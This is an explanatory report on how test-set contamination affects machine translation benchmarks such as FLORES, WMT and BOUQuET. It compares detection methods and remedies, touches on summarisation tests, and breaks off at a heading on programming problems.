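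Some researchers test for inflated scores by checking whether a model does better on the public test than on comparable new text. Others test for exposure by looking for signs that the model was trained on the test's sentences. A model can be exposed to the test without its score being inflated. Kocyigit and colleagues trained models on the English answers up to 100 times, and the models scored hardly any better.

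### Comparing the model with an uncontaminated system

If a model scores lower on new text than on a public test, the new text may simply be harder. A second system that hasn't trained on the public test can serve as a yardstick, because harder text should lower its score too. Here is an invented example:

| | Public test | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontaminated system | 40 | 30 |
| Language model | 44 | 31 |
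| Language model's lead | 4 | 1 |

The uncontaminated system lost 10 points, so the new text is about 10 points harder. The language model lost 13. If nothing else about the two texts favours either system, the extra 3 points are inflation.

Enis and Hopkins applied this reasoning to Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. Their yardsticks were Google Translate and NLLB, whose developers kept FLORES out of its training data. For new text they used BBC News, which publishes some of its articles in several languages. They matched articles that shared a picture, had a program pair up the sentences, and kept only articles that appeared after Claude's training data ended. This gave them 100 sentence pairs for each of 36 languages, which they set against 100 sentences from FLORES. Averaging their chrF++ scores over the 36 languages gives these leads, in points:

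| | On FLORES | On BBC sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Into English, Claude over NLLB | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Into English, Google over NLLB | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Out of English, Claude over NLLB | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Out of English, Google over NLLB | 3.5 | 6.5 |

In translation into English, the gap between Google and NLLB stayed about the same, while Claude's score fell one point relative to NLLB's. Enis and Hopkins estimate that FLORES overstates Claude's performance in this direction by 1 to 2 percentage points.

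Claude lost more than 2 points to NLLB when translating out of English. If contamination caused this, an evaluator who tested only that direction would have seen only the more distorted results. Contamination in this direction would also suggest that Claude had trained on copies of the benchmark and not just on the English pages.

But the results for translation from English are hard to trust. Google's lead over NLLB nearly doubled on the BBC sentences, and in some languages its scores were far too high for ordinary translation. Its English-to-Somali score was 74.1 spBLEU on BBC text, compared with 18.7 on FLORES. Enis and Hopkins suggest that BBC staff may translate articles by editing Google's output, which would make the references resemble Google's translations. Google could also have trained on the articles after the BBC published them.

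Either explanation makes Google a poor baseline for translation from English, so Enis and Hopkins stopped using it there. NLLB may be biased too. If its wording is closer to Google's than Claude's is, references edited from Google's output would also favour NLLB. In Tigrinya, where Google did suspiciously well, NLLB's lead over Claude grew from 3 points on FLORES to 9 on the BBC sentences. The test sets also had faults. All three systems scored almost zero when translating BBC text into Uzbek, probably because the references were in a different script.

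The smaller gap into English could also have a cause other than contamination. Enis and Hopkins put eight example translations from FLORES in Claude's prompt, and these may have helped it more with other FLORES sentences than with news. The gap might also be due to chance, since there were only 100 sentences per language. Claude did better relative to NLLB on FLORES than on BBC text in 29 of the 36 languages, but this doesn't rule out chance, because the FLORES tests all used the same 100 English sentences and any quirk of that sample would affect every language.

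### Rewriting the test sentences

The BBC articles differed from FLORES in topic, style and translators. Chen and colleagues avoided these differences by altering FLORES itself. They chose 200 sentences from the dev split that each contained at least two names, and had GPT-5.5 adapt every sentence and its translation to 27 locales. A locale is a language in a particular place, such as German in Germany or in Switzerland. A sentence about a mayor in Ohio might become one about a mayor in Bavaria. People who spoke the language and had lived in the place then checked the results and left about 70% of them unchanged.

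They altered the English reference along with the source, so a correct translation loses nothing, unlike in Tan and colleagues' test with replaced names.

Chen and colleagues then had 32 open models translate both versions into English. On average, scores fell by only half a point. These are some of the results, with scores in spBLEU:

| Model | Score on FLORES | Average change on altered sentences | Old words in new translations |
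|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-X-PPO-7B | 53.2 | −9.7 | 1.22% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 50.5 | −8.9 | 0.97% |
| Hy-MT2-30B-A3B | 47.5 | −2.3 | 0.66% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.2 | −0.6 | 0.73% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 43.3 | +0.9 | 0.67% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 27.1 | +0.6 | 1.14% |

Seed-X, a language model specialised in translation, and Aya Expanse, a general multilingual one, had the highest FLORES scores of all 32 models, although they have only 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their scores also fell by far the most when the names changed.

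The last column is a check for word-for-word recall. Chen and colleagues counted how often words that occur only in the original reference turned up in translations of the altered sentence. They call these false positives. If a model writes "Ohio" when the source now mentions Bavaria, it is probably reproducing memorised text. Seed-X had the highest rate, but Olmo's was nearly as high, and Olmo's score had risen slightly. Chen and colleagues therefore found no direct evidence that either of the two suspect models had memorised the FLORES text.

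The count catches a model that repeats the old reference whatever the source says, but it would miss one that recalls the reference only when it sees the original names. Given the new names, such a model has to translate without help, so its score falls and no old words appear, which is the pattern Seed-X and Aya Expanse show.

An error analysis gives another reason to suspect Seed-X. A native Chinese speaker checked ten models' translations from Chinese in the versions for China, Britain and the United States. Across the three versions, Seed-X made 61 errors and averaged 44.7 BLEU, while Qwen3.5-122B made only 27 errors but averaged 38.2. Among the nine models other than Seed-X, fewer errors generally went with a higher BLEU score, with a correlation of −0.86. Including Seed-X weakens the correlation to −0.64. Seed-X's wording is therefore closer to the references than its translation quality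 would explain, as with BLOOMZ, though to a much smaller degree.

Even so, Chen and colleagues suggest only possible overfitting, meaning that a model has adapted too closely to one test and does worse on anything slightly different. A model can overfit without training on the test sentences. The 200 sentences come from the dev split, and a developer who keeps whichever version of a model scores best on that split could end up with one suited to the style of FLORES.

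The drop could also come from trouble with local names. All eight models built for translation did worse on the altered sentences, including NLLB, which hadn't trained on FLORES. Apart from Seed-X, though, they lost at most 2.3 points, so trouble with names would explain Seed-X's result only if it were unusually bad with them, and Aya Expanse isn't a specialised translation model. It would help to know how far a contaminated model's score falls on this test, but BLOOMZ, the best-documented case, wasn't among the 32 models tested.

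The rewriting also made some versions harder and others easier. Averaged over the models, scores rose by 2.5 points for Malagasy in Madagascar and fell by 4.3 for Chinese in Singapore. This matters less when comparing models, since they all translated the same sentences. The 32 models ranked almost identically on the two versions, with a correlation of at least 0.93 in every locale.

### How predictable is the text?

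Both of these methods require new sentences with new translations. If a model's token probabilities are available, researchers can test for exposure with the benchmark alone. A common measure is the average surprise per token. For a text of n tokens:

surprise = −(1/n) × [log₂ p(token 1) + … + log₂ p(token n)]

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the surprise is 2 bits per token, and if it gives every token 1/16, the surprise is 4 bits. Training on a text lowers the surprise, so an unusually low value may mean that the model has seen the text.

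But ordinary wording also lowers a model's surprise. After "The bridge remained closed to", "traffic" is likely in any decent model of English, even one that never trained on a page about this bridge. FLORES sentences resemble the news reports and travel guides that are common on the web, so a model trained on other web pages can predict them fairly well too. Low surprise is therefore weak evidence that a model has seen the test unless there is something to compare it with.

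*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) describes earlier methods that compare a passage with random sequences. The comparison is fair only if both would be equally predictable to a model that had seen neither, which is hard to arrange for FLORES. Recent news, for example, would certainly be unseen, but it is about people and events that the training data doesn't cover. That alone could make it less predictable than FLORES.

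### Does the model prefer the published order?

Oren and colleagues found a comparison that needs no text besides the benchmark itself. A benchmark file lists its items in a fixed order. If the items are unrelated questions, there is no reason for a model to assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one unless it has trained on the file, in which case it may have learned which question follows which.

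To test this, they divide the file into sections and shuffle the items within each one several times. For each section they calculate:

s = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

If the published order of one section has a log-probability of −500 and the shuffled versions average −503, the difference s is 3. One positive value could be chance, but positive values in most of 50 sections are unlikely to be, and a standard statistical test can measure how unlikely.

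The researchers tested the method on a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia text plus ten test sets. It detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data, but none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, about four copies were enough for detection. The researchers also tested several public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination.

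The method gives a false alarm if the published order is natural enough for a model to favor it without having seen the test. Oren and colleagues checked for this by including a model trained only on biomedical papers, which couldn't have seen the benchmarks. In MMLU, a collection of 57 sets of exam questions, the method flagged 14 sets for either this model or GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. Those results can't have come from contamination, so the researchers left the 14 sets out.

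FLORES has this problem because Goyal and colleagues took three to five consecutive sentences from each article. Consider this invented example: "A ferry sank off the coast on Monday. It was carrying 40 passengers. Rescuers had found most of them by evening." Any competent model assigns this order a higher probability than one that begins with "Rescuers had found most of them", whether or not it was trained on the report. When the sentences are consecutive, a higher probability for the published order is therefore a sign that the model is competent in English.

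Even without this problem, the order test would be too narrow to settle evaluators' concerns. Oren and colleagues designed it to detect training on the benchmark file, and they warn that it can't rule out other forms of contamination, such as training on a web page that the benchmark's makers used as a source.

### Where "seven out of seven" comes from

In their survey, Uppadhyay and colleagues include a table of earlier findings that lists FLORES as contaminated in all seven models tested. They credit the table's findings to three studies and describe the methods as searches for overlapping text.

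The FLORES result comes from only one of the three studies, *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram, 2024), which used the order test. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) also used the order test, but on other benchmarks. The third study tested different models on English benchmarks such as MMLU. Three of the seven models tested on FLORES are instruction-tuned versions of three others, so the group is less varied than seven unrelated models would be.

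Ahuja and colleagues tested the seven models on seven multilingual benchmarks and concluded that 45 of the 49 model-benchmark pairs were contaminated. That share is surprisingly high, given how little contamination Oren and colleagues had found with the same method. Ahuja and colleagues report no control with a model that couldn't have seen the benchmarks, so readers can't tell how many of the 45 are false alarms.

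FLORES may have a second source of false alarms. Ahuja and colleagues spread 5,000 items evenly over each benchmark's languages, or about 25 sentences per language for FLORES-200. They then divided the items into 48 sections of about 100. If they kept each language's sentences together, a section would contain four or five languages in separate blocks, and shuffling it would produce text that changes language at almost every sentence. Any multilingual model would assign a higher probability to the unshuffled version.

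The test would probably have given the same "seven out of seven" result if these models hadn't trained on FLORES, so the result isn't evidence that they did. They may well have, because the files have been public since 2021. As Ahuja and colleagues note, the method also can't measure the extent of contamination, so even a correct result wouldn't show that the models' translation scores were too high.

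### Comparing the original with rewordings

The same table has a second figure for FLORES, from a test that Uppadhyay and colleagues ran themselves. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, one of the earlier seven models, and six newer ones. This time only 1.2% of the results pointed to contamination.

In a method adapted from *STAMP Your Content* (2025), an author prepares several rewordings of a text before publishing it, then releases one and keeps the others private. A model that has seen none of them should have no consistent preference for the released version. If it consistently prefers that version, it has probably trained on it.

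FLORES was already public, so Uppadhyay and colleagues had to create comparison texts after its release. They had a large Qwen model write nine rewordings of each item, then checked whether the models they were testing did better on the original. But a model could do better on either version because of its style, since a person wrote the original and a machine wrote the rewordings. *STAMP Your Content* states that the method doesn't apply to text that is already public, because there is no valid baseline, and suggests that other statistical tests have the same limitation.

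For FLORES, the contamination test flagged 15 of 1,252 combinations of model and language. Its threshold allows a false alarm in 5% of cases, so chance alone should have produced about 63. The test therefore found no sign of contamination, and a result so far below the expected number suggests it was biased against finding any. One possible reason is that machine-written rewordings are more predictable to language models than prose by journalists or travel writers.

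Uppadhyay and colleagues flagged Aya-Expanse-8B, one of the seven models, in only 2 of the 204 language versions of FLORES, although it had lost 8.9 points on Chen and colleagues' altered sentences. The two results are compatible if the model has adapted to the style of FLORES without memorising it, or if the rewording test is too weak to detect memorisation.

Uppadhyay and colleagues also quizzed the models, though not on FLORES. The model has to pick a benchmark's original item from among near-copies in which GPT-4.1 has replaced some words with synonyms. Random guessing would score 20%. On five of the eight benchmarks, the models averaged between 17% and 22%, no better than chance.

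The quiz works without token probabilities, but the result depends heavily on how the researchers ask. The prompt names the benchmark, and the same 100 English maths problems belong to both MGSM and AfriMGSM. When Uppadhyay and colleagues changed only the name, the share of problems that a model picked out changed by 1 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. In eight of the 85 sets, the near-copies were also so close to the originals that hardly any model could have told them apart, so a poor score there could be mistaken for a lack of contamination. Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that this is most likely in languages that GPT-4.1 writes badly, so smaller languages may look less contaminated than they are.

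### Asking the model to complete a sentence

A more direct approach is to ask the model for the test text. Oren and colleagues describe two versions. In one, researchers ask the model to write out examples from a named test set. In the other, they give it the beginning of an item and use GPT-4 to rate how closely the model's continuation matches the real ending.

An outsider can give any chatbot the start of a test sentence and check whether it continues with the exact wording. A long exact continuation is strong evidence that the model has seen the text, but the test still needs a control because some endings are easy to guess. Carlini and colleagues' check with GPT-2 showed that a model can complete some passages it hasn't trained on, and the same could happen with a few FLORES sentences.

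The bigger weakness of asking a model to complete test sentences is that it misses a lot of contamination. It detects only text the model has memorised well enough to write out, and a model can train on a page several times without reaching that point. A model that fails to complete the sentences may therefore still have trained on them. This may not matter much to an evaluator, since a model that can't recite a reference translation after reading its first half is unlikely to recite it from the German sentence alone.

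A model that can complete the English sentences has memorised them, but this doesn't show where it read them or whether they affect its translations. In Srivastava and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o filled in far fewer hidden names when given a new translation of a novel instead of the English original. A model may therefore complete the English sentences well even if its translation scores are inflated little or not at all.

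Completing the translations would be stronger evidence of contamination than completing the English sentences, because the original web pages contain only the English. A model that can finish a Samoan translation word for word has almost certainly trained on a copy of FLORES, and that copy may have included the English answers alongside the Samoan.

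## How do evaluators of translation avoid or limit the problem?

Because contamination is hard to detect afterwards, evaluators mostly try to keep the answers out of the training data. Some also change the scoring so that memorizing an answer helps a model less.

### Testing only out of English

Testing only translation out of English, as Robinson and colleagues did, completely prevents leakage from English web pages but does nothing to prevent leakage from the published translations.

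The evidence suggests that this tradeoff is usually not worth making. In Kocyigit and colleagues' experiment, training on the English text alone barely raised scores for translation into English. Training on leaked sentence pairs inflated scores in both directions, and by a larger percentage for translation from English.

The restriction makes more sense if a model may have trained on pairs between English and many other languages, as Tan and colleagues' contaminated Llama did, because such training can inflate scores for translation into English more than scores for translation from English.

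When a language is first added to a benchmark, a test from English into that language can be uncontaminated for a while, even though the reverse test may not be. In its call for new FLORES+ translations, WMT (2026) asks contributors to have people translate the sentences, normally from the original English, and to release the result under an open licence. A model whose training data ended before that release can't have been trained on the new translations, though it may have been trained on the older English sentences. The advantage disappears once developers train on data that includes the new files.

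### Who tests which direction?

WMT, the annual competition, no longer has any into-English pairs in its main task. WMT (2024) announced that it would avoid evaluating translation into English, and none of the 11 pairs in 2024, 30 in 2025 or 23 in 2026 had English as the target language. Some test suites, which are challenge sets that other researchers contribute, still cover translation into English. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026) includes one on gender bias in Turkish-to-English translation.

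Contamination is probably not the main reason. The 2024 announcement gave no reason, but it listed translation "into languages other than English" among the competition's goals, as did WMT (2025). WMT also starts from text written in the source language, so the reference in an into-English test would be a new translation that no web page contained. A likelier reason is that systems already translate into English well, which leaves less to measure.

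Developers of translation models often report results for translation both from English and into English. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation with Open Large Language Models* (Shang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports both on FLORES+ for MiLMMT-46, Xiaomi's family of models for 46 languages. Alastruey and colleagues at Meta reported both on FLORES+ and BOUQuET.

Having both directions lets a reader make a simple check. These are average spBLEU scores that Shang and colleagues report for other systems, with each system's lead over NLLB, whose developers kept FLORES out of its training data:

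| System | Out of English | Lead over NLLB | Into English | Lead over NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB | 38.1 | | 43.2 | |
| GPT-5 | 38.4 | 0.4 | 43.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.4 | 4.4 | 46.4 | 3.2 |
| Google Translate | 42.9 | 4.9 | 47.4 | 4.2 |

If GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro had benefited mainly from having memorized English pages, its lead over NLLB should be larger into English than from English. GPT-5's lead is the same in both directions, and Gemini's is smaller into English. This doesn't rule out contamination, because leaked translations could raise both leads, and other differences between the systems could hide a small gain. But it is some evidence against the particular worry that led Robinson and colleagues to drop translation into English. The comparison was possible only because Shang and colleagues tested both directions.

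One of the more suspicious results comes from translating out of English. Seed-X, the model whose into-English score fell by almost 10 points when Chen and colleagues changed the names in FLORES, scored 45.5 spBLEU from English into the languages it shares with MiLMMT-46, while the largest MiLMMT model scored 44.5. Seed-X was ahead only on spBLEU, which rewards matching the wording of the published translations. Its COMET score was slightly lower on the same sentences, and on WMT24++, a newer test, it was 2.3 points behind on XCOMET, another learned metric.

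Memorisation is one possible explanation. Another is that Shang and colleagues used XCOMET to select the translations they fine-tuned MiLMMT on, which may have raised the model's learned-metric scores relative to its spBLEU.

### New text every year

WMT protects its tests mainly by building new ones each year. It also requires that the source text was originally written in the source language, a rule that Kreutzer and colleagues trace to the 2019 edition. The rule was a response to translationese, but it also affects contamination. In a Czech→English test that follows it, the Czech comes from the web and a translator writes the English for the test. A page crawled before the test was built therefore contains only the source text, whereas in a FLORES test into English it contains the reference translation, because the English side came from the web.

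For the 2025 edition, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, looked for the most recent text available, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. Much of it was only a few months old:

| Kind of text | Where it came from | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| News | News sites (for English, only opinion pieces) | February 2025 |
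| Social media | Threads on Mastodon, a social network | March and April 2025 |
| English fiction | Two chapters of an amateur story | April 2025 |
| Japanese fiction | Two short stories by Yamamoto Shūgorō | 1938 and 1942 |

The Japanese stories are an exception. Kocmi and colleagues took them from a digital archive that had only recently added them, but text that old could easily have been elsewhere online already. Even if a model's training data included the stories, it would have contained only the source text, unless someone had also published a Chinese translation.

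Some of the other text may never have been on a public page. Kocmi and colleagues couldn't find enough Czech posts on Mastodon, so they used messages that people had typed into a translation service and agreed to share. For the speech tests, a program transcribed short clips from YouTube videos. A model might have trained on captions of the same videos, but the captions might not match the transcripts word for word.

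WMT's schedule provides further protection. In 2024 participants received the source texts on 27 June and had to submit their translations by 4 July. WMT released the references only after the deadline. With the extra test suites, the material could exceed 100,000 sentences, so participants couldn't realistically cheat by translating it by hand in a week. The 2026 edition allowed two weeks, from 18 June to 2 July, and the organisers planned to collect translations from online services and popular language models in the same period.

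### What happens to an old WMT test?

This protection lasts only until developers train on newer data. Kocmi and colleagues published the 2025 sources, references, human ratings and several systems' submitted translations of each document in a public GitHub repository. A model trained in late 2026 could have all of this in its training data.

WMT (2026) suggests that participants use past test sets while developing their systems. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a language model produce several candidate translations and compared ways of choosing the best one on the 2025 test. This is fine when the final result comes from new text. But such a system's score on the 2025 test may be too high even if no model memorised a sentence, because the developers chose the method that scored best on that test.

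Shang and colleagues included the source sentences of the WMT tests from 2015 to 2023 in their fine-tuning data, paired with new machine translations instead of the human references. The training therefore didn't teach the model the reference translations, but it did give the model practice in translating the test sentences.

New text is also expensive, which limits how much there can be. In the 2025 test, the English news part has 14 documents and the fiction part has two. Human judges rated systems for only about half of the language pairs. FLORES+ covers more than 200 languages, and no yearly competition is likely to match that. Scores from different years also aren't comparable, particularly since Kocmi and colleagues began using a program to pick the documents that looked hardest to translate.

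A new test alone doesn't make automatic scores reliable. In 2025, a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human judges rated it considerably lower than the best systems. The organisers hadn't released the references, so the system could hardly have memorised them, and something other than contamination must have raised its automatic scores.

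### WMT24++ and the return of the original problem

Google's WMT24++ extends WMT's 2024 test to 55 languages. Like FLORES, it was built by having people translate a set of English texts. WMT planned to take the English part of the 2024 test from news, social media, fiction and speech, so most of it was probably on the web before the competition.

The WMT24++ text was new in 2024, but by December 2026 it was about two and a half years old, and developers had had plenty of time to collect the pages it came from. Testing German-to-English translation on WMT24++ would now have the same weakness as testing it on FLORES, because the answer is the English original. The speech part may be less exposed, since the organisers used software to transcribe it.

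WMT24++ was translated from English, so evaluators can keep English pages in the training data from revealing the reference translations by testing only in that direction. Shang and colleagues report WMT24++ scores only for translation from English. But the benchmark's translations have been public since 2025, so it is becoming less protected against contamination in that direction too.

Researchers keep translating the same English texts into more languages. WMT invites them to contribute new FLORES+ translations and to extend WMT24++, and Dale and colleagues report that seven of the eight contributions they accepted in 2025 extended or revised existing datasets. As with FLORES, each added language creates another into-English test with the same English answers.

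### Text that nobody has published before

Linguists wrote the sentences in BOUQuET themselves instead of taking them from web pages. Andrews and colleagues gave them a list of features to cover, such as different verb tenses and grammatical persons, slang, and emojis. The linguists arranged the sentences in eight kinds of paragraphs, including fiction, dialogue, instructions and social media comments. They wrote 1,750 sentences in total, about 250 in each of the seven original languages.

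The linguists also wrote the English versions, so neither side of a sentence pair was online before the release, except for very common phrases. Until then, a crawler could not have collected the answers to a test in either direction. In a WMT test, the source text has usually been online already, and only the translation is new.

BOUQuET has since grown. According to Alastruey and colleagues, the 2026 version has sentences composed in eight languages other than English. Contributors who translate them into more languages don't have to start from English. Andrews and colleagues give the example of a Quechua speaker who translates from Spanish.

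For most languages, though, the source in an into-English test is still a translation. A Spanish→English test on the sentences first written in Spanish has an original source, but in a Quechua→English test on those sentences, both the Quechua source and the English reference are translations from Spanish. BOUQuET therefore removes the old web pages as a source of answers but does not completely remove translationese.

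Inventing the text also has drawbacks. Linguists working through a list of grammatical features may not write the way people normally do. Andrews and colleagues found that the models they tested scored higher on BOUQuET than on an older test of news, chat and health text, which suggests BOUQuET is easier to translate. They count this as an advantage because volunteers can contribute without much expertise, but an easy test is worse at separating strong systems.

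### What releasing BOUQuET changed

Once Meta released BOUQuET, developers could download the English sentences together with their translations, which is the most damaging kind of leak.

Andrews and colleagues described the BOUQuET benchmark in February 2025. A year later, in February 2026, Shang and colleagues listed it among the sources of fine-tuning data for their translation model, along with the development split of FLORES+ and the old WMT tests. They had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 translate each source sentence, then kept the best candidate according to two learned metrics. The final dataset had about 264,000 sentence pairs, nearly all with English on one side.

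MiLMMT was trained on BOUQuET's own sentences with good machine translations as the responses, whereas BLOOMZ was apparently trained on the official FLORES references. The machine translations will often be worded differently from BOUQuET's official references, so the effect on BLEU should be smaller. But any later BOUQuET score for MiLMMT would still be hard to compare with that of a model that hasn't been trained on those sentences. Shang and colleagues didn't report a BOUQuET score, and instead tested MiLMMT on WMT24++ and on the other public split of FLORES+, which comes from different articles.

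In August, Han, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation*, trained the same models further. They kept the source sentences from the earlier data and discarded the reference translations. The model wrote eight translations of each sentence, and training made the higher-rated ones more likely. This is source-only exposure, but in the kind tested by Kocyigit and colleagues, the model only read the source text. Their finding that source text alone has little effect may not apply here, because the model repeatedly attempts the translation and gets feedback.

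### Gated downloads and withheld references

Dataset publishers can slow contamination by gating their files, so that users must log in and accept conditions before downloading them. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Tailoring MT to Audience and Intent*, gated a dataset they derived from BOUQuET and WMT24++ to keep web crawlers from collecting it and developers from training on it by accident. They list BOUQuET itself as gated and kept its terms for their dataset, as its licence requires. The first term evidently restricts training, since they exempt one folder from it on the grounds that the folder is training data.

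Requiring a login to download a benchmark keeps out crawlers, but not developers who log in. The terms of use may discourage deliberate training on the benchmark, but someone has to notice a violation and act on it. BOUQuET ended up in Shang and colleagues' fine-tuning data, whatever terms applied when they obtained it.

Every copy of a gated dataset must also be gated. Merx and colleagues' release contains 1,358 English sentences from BOUQuET in its main files, and if they had put it on an open page, the gate on the original would not have protected those sentences. The many copies of FLORES suggest that such a careless upload is likely.

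Withholding part of a test is safer because the hidden text can't be copied into training data. Andrews and colleagues planned to keep 522 BOUQuET sentences hidden at first. Because both the sentences and their translations were new, hiding them protects tests of translation from English and into English, unlike Facebook's private FLORES split.

Outsiders can't run a hidden test themselves. They have to send their translations to whoever holds the references and trust that person to score them correctly. Testing a commercial model also means sending the source sentences to the company that runs it, even if the company never sees the references. WMT avoids some of these problems by hiding its references only until the deadline, but then it needs a new test every year.

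### Scoring without a reference

Evaluators can prevent human reference translations from leaking by not producing any. WMT planned to do this for many language pairs in its 2026 competition, and to have people judge all submitted systems except obviously broken ones. It also decided not to publish preliminary rankings based on automatic scores.

Human judges reward a memorised translation if it is good, but not for matching a reference, and this can make a large difference. In 2025 the human references reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs for which Kocmi and colleagues report this comparison. A model that recited every reference would have scored 100 on BLEU but would presumably have missed the top group in the other nine pairs.

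Where WMT commissioned references in 2026, it encouraged translators to start from machine output and correct it. This saves money, but it can favour the system that produced the first draft, as may have happened with Google Translate in Enis and Hopkins's BBC test. Even a new reference can therefore bias scores in a way that looks like contamination.

Learned metrics are a cheaper substitute for human judges. Shang and colleagues scored WMT24++ with XCOMET and COMETKiwi, which can estimate quality from the source and the output alone. A model that reproduced memorised copies of the published translations would get no credit for matching their exact wording, only for their estimated quality.

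But a developer can train a model to score well on a particular metric. Han and colleagues used the average of XCOMET and COMETKiwi as the training reward, then evaluated the model with the same two metrics. On WMT24++, the scores rose by 2.75 and 2.44 points. On FLORES+, spBLEU fell by 1.21 points on average. Han and colleagues give this fall less weight because spBLEU penalises good translations that use different words from the reference. It does, but a gain on a metric used for training is also weak evidence of better translation. The XCOMET score also rose by 1.17 points when the metric was given the reference, but that is still a version of the same metric.

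### Removing test text and reporting what was done

Developers can also search their training data for test sentences and delete any they find. Only this remedy can remove the original English pages from a model's training data, because the evaluator has no control over those pages. The search should also cover translations in every language, even if the evaluator plans to test only one, because contamination can carry over between translation directions.

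If it is too late to change the training data, the developer can drop the affected test items. OpenAI did this with GPT-3's clean subsets, and Kocyigit and colleagues did it before training their models. But two developers will usually drop different items, so their scores no longer come from the same test. Outsiders can't check either kind of search unless the training data is public.

Readers therefore depend on what developers report, which is often very little. Kreutzer and colleagues found that FLORES-200 was among the most popular tests of text generation in releases of open multilingual models, but that developers used different metrics and sometimes didn't state which languages they tested.

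Shang and colleagues are more open than most about their data. They name their fine-tuning sources, which do not include WMT24++ or the FLORES+ test split. It is harder to tell what was in the 4.9 billion sentence pairs they used at an earlier stage. They downloaded every English and Chinese collection available from OPUS, a large library of translated text, and cleaned the result with general rules, language identification and a check that the two sides meant the same thing. None of these steps would remove a correctly translated test pair, such as one from FLORES.

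WMT has moved from restricting training data to asking participants to describe it. In 2024 its constrained track allowed only listed data and a few older models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Those two were released in 2023, so they couldn't have been trained on pages from 2024. In 2026 participants in that track could use any data if their model had fewer than 20 billion parameters and they released its weights. Outsiders can at least use the weights to test for memorisation themselves. All participants also had to fill in a questionnaire about their system and describe their training data in a paper.

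### The remedies compared

Most of these remedies delay contamination, so the test's age relative to the model's training data matters as much as the remedy.

| Remedy | Leak it closes | Leak it leaves open | Main cost | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing only out of English | English pages that contain the answers | Published translations | No direct test of how well a model understands other languages | Until models train on the translations |
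| New web text in its original language | Old pages and old test files | Pages that contain the source text | New translations every year, in few languages | Until models train on the released test |
| Sentences written for the test | Web pages in either direction | Copies made after release | Linguists' time and possibly less natural text | Until models train on the released test |
| Withheld references | Answers, if they were never public | English originals that were already online | Outsiders can't score their own systems | As long as the references stay private |
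| Scoring without references | Credit for matching the reference's wording | Recited translations that are good in themselves | Paying judges, or relying on metrics that developers can train for | No fixed limit with human judges |
| Gated downloads | Crawlers | Deliberate training and copies without a gate | A login and conditions for every user | Until someone posts an open copy |
| Removing test text from training data | Every copy the search finds, including English pages | Copies the search misses | A search that outsiders usually can't verify | For that model, unless later training adds the text again |

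## How is the same problem handled in summarisation, code and other generation tasks?

Tests of summarisation, programming and other kinds of generation also pair an input with an expected answer, and either may have been on the web before the test existed. With FLORES, the direction of translation determines which. Other benchmarks differ:

| Test | Input | Expected answer | Already online |
|---|---|---|---|
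| FLORES, out of English | English sentence | Its translation | The input |
| FLORES, into English | Translated sentence | The English original | The answer |
| XSum (news summaries) | BBC article without its first sentence | That first sentence | Both, on one page |
| WikiBio (biographies) | Fact box from a Wikipedia article | The article's opening sentence | Both, on one page |
| WebNLG (facts to text) | Facts from a public database | Sentences that people wrote for the test | The input |
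| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Contest problem | Any program that works | The problem and many people's solutions |

A page that contains both the input and the answer could be a worse source of contamination than the pages behind FLORES. Kocyigit and colleagues found that training on the source text and its translation together raised translation scores far more than training on either alone.

### Summaries from the same page as the article

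XSum is a summarisation dataset built automatically from BBC news articles. Each reference summary is the first sentence of an article, which was removed from the input text, as Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) explain in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*. A model trained on the original page has therefore been trained on the reference summary, followed directly by the input. However, it learned to predict the article from the summary rather than the summary from the article, as the test requires, which may make recall harder.

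The evidence that models recite these summaries is weak. In a table of earlier findings, Uppadhyay and colleagues list XL-Sum, a multilingual set also made from BBC pages, as contaminated in five of seven models. They credit that figure to the same group of studies as the "seven out of seven" for FLORES, and it probably comes from the same order test, which can't show whether a model can reproduce a summary.

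GPT-3's summarisation scores, by contrast, suggest that it was not reciting the references. The usual score for summaries, ROUGE, counts wording shared with the reference, much as BLEU does, so a model that was reciting the references would score very high. Goyal, Li and Durrett found that GPT-3's summaries scored about 7 points lower on one version of ROUGE than those of earlier models trained specifically to summarise, yet people clearly preferred GPT-3's.

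They still didn't trust the old test sets for their human comparison, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-3 had trained on. They collected 100 new articles each from CNN and the BBC, published between March and June 2022, and asked three people per article to pick the best and worst of three summaries. The judges saw no reference summary, so the researchers didn't need to write any. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023) similarly used 50 new items for each of five summarisation tasks, all from after September 2021, when the training data of OpenAI's models ended.

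Mille, Sedoc and colleagues (2024) did this on a larger scale in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation and Summarization*. They gathered nearly 3,000 BBC articles from 2023 and 2024 in English, Spanish and Swahili, and used the bold opening paragraph of each page as the reference. This has the same weakness as XSum, since any later crawl collects the article and its reference together, so only the date protects the test. The references also varied in quality, and filtering left 1,367 usable examples in Swahili, the only language for which anyone submitted summaries.

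Testing on new articles doesn't make ROUGE a fair comparison either. The one submitted system had trained on older Swahili BBC articles from XL-Sum, and it beat GPT-3.5 by 15.9 to 10.4 on ROUGE-2, which measures two-word overlap. GPT-3.5 scored higher on BARTScore, a learned metric. The submitted system can't have memorised articles that were newer than its training set, so its ROUGE advantage presumably came from learning how the BBC writes its opening paragraphs.

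### Dated programming problems

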